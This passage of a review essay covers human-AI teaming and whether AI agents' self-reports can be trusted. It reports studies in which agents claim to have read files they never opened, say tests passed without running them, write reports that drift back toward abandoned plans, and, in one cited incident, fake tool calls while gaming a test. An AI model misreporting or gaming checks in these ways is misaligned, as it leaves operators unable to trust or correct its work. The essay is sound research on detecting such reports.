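Operators also talk to the system and to colleagues. Language models can follow those conversations, but they are worse at keeping track of who knows what. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023) describes an AI agent that tells its team it is going to a room it can't reach. When asked whether a teammate thinks the agent knows what is in the room, such agents often overlooked that they had never got there.

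Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, gave three later models the transcripts of six search tasks, totalling 1,142 utterances. In each task, one person moved through a building while another used an incomplete map to direct them by voice. The models recorded each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance, and the researchers compared these records with records that two people made using video. The models handled straightforward language but made systematic errors when they had to reason about space or interpret the false starts of ordinary speech. Some errors were unavoidable because the transcript doesn't show when a searcher enters a room without mentioning it.

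In a later framework, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, sort the differences between partners' mental models into four types. For the search aircraft, they might look like this:

- Omission: the aircraft has measured a headwind, and the operator hasn't heard about it.
- Belief contradiction: the operator thinks the eastern sector is finished, and the aircraft's record shows that it isn't.
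- False belief: the operator thinks there are two targets, and there are three.
- Unsupported belief: the operator assumes that the rescue team has left, and nothing confirms or contradicts this.

The framework was applied to 20 pairs of people who had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One partner had written descriptions of the targets and the other had the better binoculars. A language model found 1,447 discrepancies, from 44 to 176 per pair, and most were omissions. A report can fix an omission, but a system that reported every one would send far too much, because partners with different jobs don't need all the same knowledge.

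Each pair played four levels, and the average number of discrepancies in the first three correlated with the number in the fourth at 0.56. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that this may only mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. They checked the detector against performance by comparing just two pairs, which is too few to validate it. The framework may help identify teams that communicate badly, but the study doesn't show that the framework can determine what one person believes at a given moment.

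Early warnings are even harder to give. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a measure based on people's messages and decisions explained 51 per cent of the variation in teams' final performance, but a measure based only on the first quarter of their messages explained 8 per cent.

The most detailed data on what people were thinking come from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*. They had 25 pairs of people perform the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route by text message and a follower draws it. Participants answered brief questions during the task, then went back over their actions and labelled what they had been thinking at each one. The dataset has 2,987 labelled actions. Six language models, two of them trained on part of the data, then tried to predict the labels:

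| What the models predicted | Accuracy for guides | Accuracy for followers |
|---|---|---|
| How clear the shared goal seemed | 35–56% | 55–88% |
| Whether the partner seemed to understand | 34–58% | 67–84% |
| The person's own reasoning | 23–33% | 52–70% |

An operator is more like the guide, who knows the aim and monitors someone else's progress. The models were worst at predicting guides. For both roles, private reasoning was the hardest part to predict, probably because less of it appears in the conversation.

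Even these scores may overstate the models' ability. The models received the person's earlier labels as well as the conversation, which a system on a real mission wouldn't have. A program that always answered "understood and aligned" would also have scored about 65 per cent overall, because people in the test sessions gave their partner that label for about 65 per cent of actions, averaged over both roles. The labels are also people's own accounts, which may be tidier than their thoughts were at the time.

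### When to repeat a message

A system can decide whether to repeat a message without being certain what the operator believes. The STEAM rule compares the expected loss from silence with the burden of sending the message. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator missed an update, repeating it takes 1 unit of attention, and an uncorrected error does harm equal to 10 units. The expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the message is worth repeating, but it would not be if the chance were below 10 per cent.

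The threshold is the harm of repeating the message divided by the harm of the error. If the error would be 100 times as harmful as repeating the message, the system should repeat it whenever the chance that the operator missed it is above 1 per cent, and none of the methods above is accurate enough to justify silence. If the error would be only twice as harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a rough estimate is often enough.

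The same sum shows when it is worth estimating beliefs at all. Suppose the software detects missed updates as well as the 2021 surgery software detected mistaken trainees. It catches 77 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 45 per cent of the other cases. If messages cost 1, errors cost 10 and a repeated message always works, these are the costs per 100 updates:

| Updates the operator misses | Never repeat | Always repeat | Repeat when the software detects a miss |
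|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 58 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 98 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 177 |

The estimates help only if the operator misses between about 6 and 21 per cent of updates. Below that range, the false alarms do more harm than the errors the estimates prevent. Above it, the system does better to repeat every update, because the software overlooks too many misses. Better detection would widen the range, as would adjusting the alarms to how often the particular operator misses updates.

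A repeated message may also fail for the same reason as the first. If the operator is still on the radio and has only a 50 per cent chance of reading the second message, the expected benefit in the first example falls from 2 to 1, and the repeat only breaks even.

*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (2023) proposes that software not intervene when it has low confidence in its estimate of people's mental states. This is reasonable for advice, because a recommendation based on a wrong guess can mislead people. An accurate report of a delay is much less likely to mislead them. If being unaware of the delay could have serious consequences, doubt about whether the operator knows is a reason to send the report.

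### Asking, correcting and repeating

A system that reports selectively could ask its operator to confirm each important message, as well as inferring what the operator believes. The Socratic coach, for example, kept the task paused until the participant clicked a button. But a click is weak evidence of understanding, because people sometimes click without reading. Feeling that a partner has understood is weak evidence too. In the ALMANAC study, people reported more alignment when the guide could watch the follower draw, but these pairs scored 65 per cent for route accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for pairs whose guide couldn't watch.

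Having the operator reply with the new start time would be better, because it would show that they received the number. But asking whether they have seen the new time takes about as much attention as telling them again, so the system might as well repeat a short message.

A system can sometimes learn what it needs from a choice its operator has to make anyway. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that robots influence people to reveal their goals at critical decision points. The search aircraft could ask at minute 120 whether to leave or keep searching. An operator who answers "You've only had forty minutes, keep going" evidently knows about the late start.

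Operators could also correct the machine's estimate themselves. While collecting training data for the coach, Seo and colleagues had participants click on their intended destination, and prompted them if they went five steps without doing so. Afterwards the participants watched a replay and fixed any wrong entries. This suits destinations because people know where they mean to go, but an operator who has missed a delay can't report being unaware of it.

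The software could instead display its estimate of what the operator believes, with a line such as "Assumed known: search starts at minute 80". But an operator who reads that line learns the start time from it, just as they would have from the missing report. A full list of such assumptions would be a continuous display, which selective reporting was supposed to replace.

Repeating important items requires the least inference. Before the mission, the designer and operator can agree on a few facts the operator must not miss, such as a fuel leak or a missed deadline, and the aircraft can repeat these until the operator responds. The list has to stay short, or operators will learn to ignore it. The aircraft then uses its estimate of the operator's beliefs only to decide whether to report smaller matters, such as a two-minute delay, where a mistake does little harm. But many of these matter so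 little that the designer could leave them out of reports without any such estimate.

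## Whether AI agents' reports are accurate and people can check them

Leaving facts out of a report is safe only if the remaining facts are true, and all three views of reporting assume that they are. That assumption is usually reasonable for a search aircraft's arrival time, because software calculates it from position and speed. But an AI agent writes its own account of its work, and the account is equally fluent whether or not the agent did what it describes. An operator who comes back after two hours can check the account against the trace, which may be hundreds of steps long.

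The harm a false account does depends on how the agent reports. An operator with a continuous display sees a wrong reason or prediction and may act on it. If the agent reports selectively, or only when it departs from the plan, the operator may see nothing. For example, if an agent skips part of a job and doesn't mention it, the operator assumes from the silence that the job went to plan.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

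Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim, which they define as reporting work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. They gave agents five reviewing jobs. One was to go through a software team's backlog of 519 documents and write a one-page planning brief, another was to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs, and the other three were code reviews.

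All five jobs were feasible. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files, and each collection was small enough to fit in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of every commercial model they tested. In the instructions, they asked the agent to explain how it had decided what its review would cover, and they did not pressure it to hide anything. Eleven models did each job 20 times. A twelfth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused the three code reviews but did the other two jobs 20 times each, for a total of 1,140 runs.

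A program searched each agent's trace for lines of text that occur in only one file, to find out what the agent had read. It counted a file as touched if even one such line had reached the agent or a subagent it had delegated work to. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of files the agent had touched and sorted the reports into three categories. The table shows what an agent that had opened 400 of the 519 documents might write in each category.

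| Category | Example | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | "I read 400 of the 519 documents." | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission | "These are the main risks in the backlog." | 213 | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | "I read all 519 documents." | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the last two categories. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

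Omissions and overclaims are worth counting separately because models differ in which they produce. Grok 4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 8 of its 100 runs, the fewest of any model, but left a gap unmentioned in 54. Claude Opus 5 had no omissions. When it missed files, it either said so (25 runs) or claimed to have read everything (36 runs). A test that counted only false statements would have ranked Grok 4.6 first, although its operator would usually have been just as unaware of the gap.

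The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reported success while failing, and agents that left gaps in their reviews missed more of them. Agents that touched every file missed 32 per cent of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent. An honest report is therefore no sign of thorough work, but the operator can learn from it that somebody still has to finish the review.

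Opening a file doesn't guarantee that an agent has checked it, either. When a model was given a single defective proof, it approved the proof in some runs after restating the flawed step in its correct form. In those runs, it also stated that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one without any. Counting opened files would not reveal this kind of false claim.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegation would help. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, they required subagents in half and forbade them in the rest. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 per cent. They conclude that delegation does not make agents more honest. The operator still benefits, because with fewer incomplete runs the total number of misleading reports fell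 from 276 to 183.

These rates come from demanding jobs and shouldn't be applied to everything agents do. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Plans, logs and summaries in everyday work

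*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Each session could leave three records: the plan and the final report, which the agent wrote, and a log of the agent's actions, which the surrounding software recorded. To compare these records, the researchers reduced each to a sequence of actions, classified into six types such as reading, writing and running commands.

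A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. A report that omits the rest may still tell a developer who asked for a bug fix everything they need, but it limits what they can check without opening the log. When a language model estimated from the report alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, its average score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

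Agents also dropped an average of 27.7 per cent of the steps in their stated plans. To measure how far the work departed from the plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of items that two sequences share in the same order. For a plan P and a log L, where |P| is the number of planned steps:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

A second score shows whether the report R resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

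Repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it, reads it again and edits it again, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so the divergence is one-third. The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one of the two is in the log, so the repair score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

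The median repair score across the sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score tended to rise the further agents diverged from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Reports matched the log when agents kept to their plans, but once agents departed from their plans, their reports shifted towards what they had originally said they would do.

Some of this correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. Both use the same log, so a log with only one or two types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report poorly. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

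If the finding holds, it is a problem for operators who agree on a plan and then rely on hearing about departures, because the sessions that departed furthest from the plan would produce the reports that most resemble the plan relative to the work done. The departures may do no harm. How far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code, and some steps were probably not worth doing once the agent had seen the files. But operators still need to know when an agent drops a step they were counting on, such as a test run before a release.

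Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model judged 67 per cent of the claims to be supported, compared with 36 per cent in the human coding. Agreement was poor (Cohen's kappa = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they drew no conclusion about the overall rate of false claims.

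Two agents reported outcomes without taking the actions that would have produced or confirmed them. One reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. The other reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project, but according to the log, it had only inspected files and earlier results.

Both Smyth and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a larger study, a 2026 analysis by Tang and others of 20,574 coding sessions. In that study, inaccurate self-reporting accounted for about 23 per cent of the episodes in which agents and developers were at odds. Most of the episodes overall took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no damage.

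### False reports and intent to deceive

An agent that reports unfinished work as finished may seem to be lying, but a trace can't establish that. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, avoid the question by defining what they call agent completion unfaithfulness without reference to intent. They ask two yes-or-no questions about each run. Does the trace support the conclusion that the agent completed the task as the user required? Does the final report claim or strongly imply that it did? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the report is unfaithful when

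φ(execution) < φ(report)

That happens only when the first answer is no and the second is yes.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise a weather forecast, but the file is missing, so the agent uses seasonal averages. If the agent says so, its report is faithful even though the task failed. If it presents the averages as the forecast, the report is unfaithful, even if the weather turns out to match. The definition includes strong implications, so it can also cover some reports that Smyth and colleagues would count as omissions. It doesn't cover an agent that finishes a task and fails to say so.

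The same false report can have several causes. An agent may lose track of which files it opened, or repeat a subagent's claim without checking it. Its training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete. Smyth and colleagues think the last explanation is plausible, though they did not test it, because a grader who sees only the final message can't tell finished work from a convincing claim and may mark down a report that admits a gap. They cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

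The right remedy depends on why agents fail to disclose problems. If it is mainly because nobody asked them to, an instruction should fix it. Xu and colleagues tested such an instruction on small open models, using tasks that included missing or inaccessible files. When the prompt told the agent to report its failures and limitations, the share of unfaithful runs fell from 58 to 38 per cent for Gemma3-12B. For Qwen3-8B it fell to 33 per cent, from 74 per cent with a neutral prompt and 81 per cent with one that urged the agent not to give up.

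The instruction helped a great deal, but reports were still unfaithful in at least a third of the runs. Xu and colleagues lowered the rates further, to 14 and 10 per cent, by combining the instruction with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. When the monitor estimates a high risk of an unfaithful report, it prompts the agent to review what it did. But a company that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the developer to run such a monitor.

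### Whether people notice the errors

Misleading reports would do less harm if operators usually caught them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's trace combined summaries, screenshots and descriptions of its steps.

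In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two. Participants described the trace as long and repetitive, which made it hard to come back to after doing something else.

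The second study tried shorter ways to present a finished run. Participants saw the agent's answer with one of three summaries and decided whether the answer was right:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps.
- A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

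Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each format was tested on its own set of tasks, and each set had only two wrong answers, so easier tasks could explain the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other formats.

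Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page along the way, and a summary of the steps won't show the mistake. Any display that adds reasons to a report carries a similar risk, because a plausible reason can make a wrong result more convincing.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

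| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface raised participants' confidence by 0.56 standard deviations but their accuracy by only 0.18, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants got no better at catching errors, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

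People who found an error took less time with the interface (230 seconds on average, compared with 271), but those who missed one were more confident in their mistake. With so few participants, the size of that effect is very uncertain (95 per cent interval: 0.01 to 1.88), and the interval for the overall rise in confidence includes zero.

A likely reason for the false confidence is that the ticks repeated the agent's own claims in a format that resembled an independent check. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have evened out the results, though several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

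### Clearer traces and easier questions

Three other groups have built tools that make traces easier to read, and two of them report much larger gains in accuracy. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timing. The researchers compared it with an existing dashboard by asking eight people questions about two research runs, such as how the agent had spent its time. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a tree with the failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, half with VibeTrace and half with a coding agent's ordinary text log.

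| Tool | Participants | Correct answers, comparison display | Correct answers, new tool | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 | 80% | 93% | 145 s → 90 s |
| VibeTrace | 20 | 76% | 95% | 100 s → 44 s |

People in both studies answered faster and more accurately. AgentGUI's participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. AgentGUI's gain in accuracy is less certain than its gain in speed, because a score of 50 per cent pulled down the older dashboard's average.

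The tasks were easier than the one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set. Zhao and colleagues asked people to find facts and told them where to look. Some of the VibeTrace questions were closer to real checking because they asked people to locate an error or explain its cause. But people who are asked where an error occurred already know there was one. Operators who receive a confident report have to decide whether to look for an error at all, and neither study tested that.

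Before they built VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agent-written summaries and preferred records of observable actions. People don't always act on that preference. In one case the researchers describe, a user opened three failed steps in the tree, then relied on the agent's closing summary to learn what had caused the failures, even though he had the full trace open. The summary seems to have been right.

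*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's run as a tree of decisions, including directions the agent ruled out or put off. In the study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other outputs. Participants rated the agent's decisions as easier to understand with Atlas than with a standard chat window and file viewer (a median of 6.0 compared with 3.8). Their median workload score was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 compared with 12.0 on a scale of 0 to 20.

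The chat window contained the same information about rejected directions, but participants often couldn't find it. So the study is good evidence that layout affects what people feel able to understand. Suh and colleagues state that they did not measure whether people check results more accurately. The new interface in the Grunde-McLaughlin study also made people more confident, so better ratings alone are not very reassuring.

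The most relevant result from Atlas is a single incident among the six participants who went on using it for about a week. One of them had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A readable trace ought to reveal this kind of error, though one case isn't enough to tell how often it would.

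All three teams tested their own tools, each on 8 to 20 people and mostly in single sessions. Each team also chose the comparison display, and AgentGUI's and VibeTrace's developers wrote the questions. These limits don't make the results wrong, but a different group might find smaller gains, especially with operators who have used their existing tools for months.

### Making a report easier to check

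These studies suggest that reports to operators should link claims to evidence, list what the agent did not do, and include a section that a program compiles from the log. Researchers have tested parts of each change, but not the versions that look most promising.

Links are the most familiar way to let people check a report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that claims about actions and claims about outcomes need different links. "I edited the file" can link to the edit, but "All tests pass" has to link to a successful test run that took place after the last edit. If the log contains no such run, the interface could mark the claim as unverified. They have not tested this proposal with users.

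Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included links in their final interface, and people using it found errors faster but did not find more of them. A link takes the reader to the evidence, but the reader must still judge whether it supports the claim. Participants sometimes believed a wrong answer because evidence was present. Marking missing evidence might work better because it gives the operator a reason to doubt a specific claim, which none of the ticks and screenshots did.

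Omissions contain no false statement to link, so a report can address them by listing what the agent did not do. Participants in the second Grunde-McLaughlin study praised the lists of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. Atlas users also valued the rejected directions, and several treated them as ideas for next steps. But both teams tested these lists only together with other features, so it isn't clear what the lists contributed.

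When a job has a definite scope, a program can report what was covered more reliably than the agent can. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to explain how it had scoped its review, but most of the incomplete reports were still misleading. A program could compare the files the operator assigned with those the agent opened, and add one line to the report: "Opened 400 of 519 documents; the other 119 are listed here." This line is only a few words longer than the false claim to have read all 519, so an accurate report can still be short.

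Smyth and colleagues' measurements show that a program can produce such a line, though nobody has tested whether operators make better decisions with it. It would work less well for open-ended jobs, such as finding the best supplier of a part, because the agent has no complete list of suppliers to check off. Several participants in the Grunde-McLaughlin study worried that there were better sources the agent had never visited.

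A program could compile other parts of the report from the log too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the log and the plan beside the agent's report, and marking planned steps that have no matching action. If an agent skipped the tests but reported that they had passed, its operator would see that the step was missing. This would suit operators who agree on a plan first, because they would no longer depend on the agent to report when it departed from the plan.

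Programs are good at counting files and matching commands, but judging whether a log supports a sentence is harder. The language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used for this was much too lenient. Xu and colleagues found that other models, given an agent's full trace, detected unfaithful reports with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.77 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). An operator who treated such a model's approval as proof could become falsely confident, like the people who trusted the green ticks.

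Automatic checks can still help find missing work. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, and sends the agent back if something is missing. In a trial with four small models, one audit raised completion rates by 6 to 34 percentage points. The scoring program checked only that the required files existed, so the trial doesn't show whether the manager would notice a file with the wrong contents.

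The log has to come from software that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. That was an extreme case, but a report compiled from a faked log would repeat the agent's false account and make it look more trustworthy.

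Even a genuine log may describe what the agent tried to do rather than what happened. For example, the participant who trusted the log of the food order had no reason to open the cart. For important outcomes, a program could check the result directly, by reading the cart or rerunning the tests, and message the operator only when the result differs from the agent's report. The message could be as short as "Agent reported three items; cart contains two."
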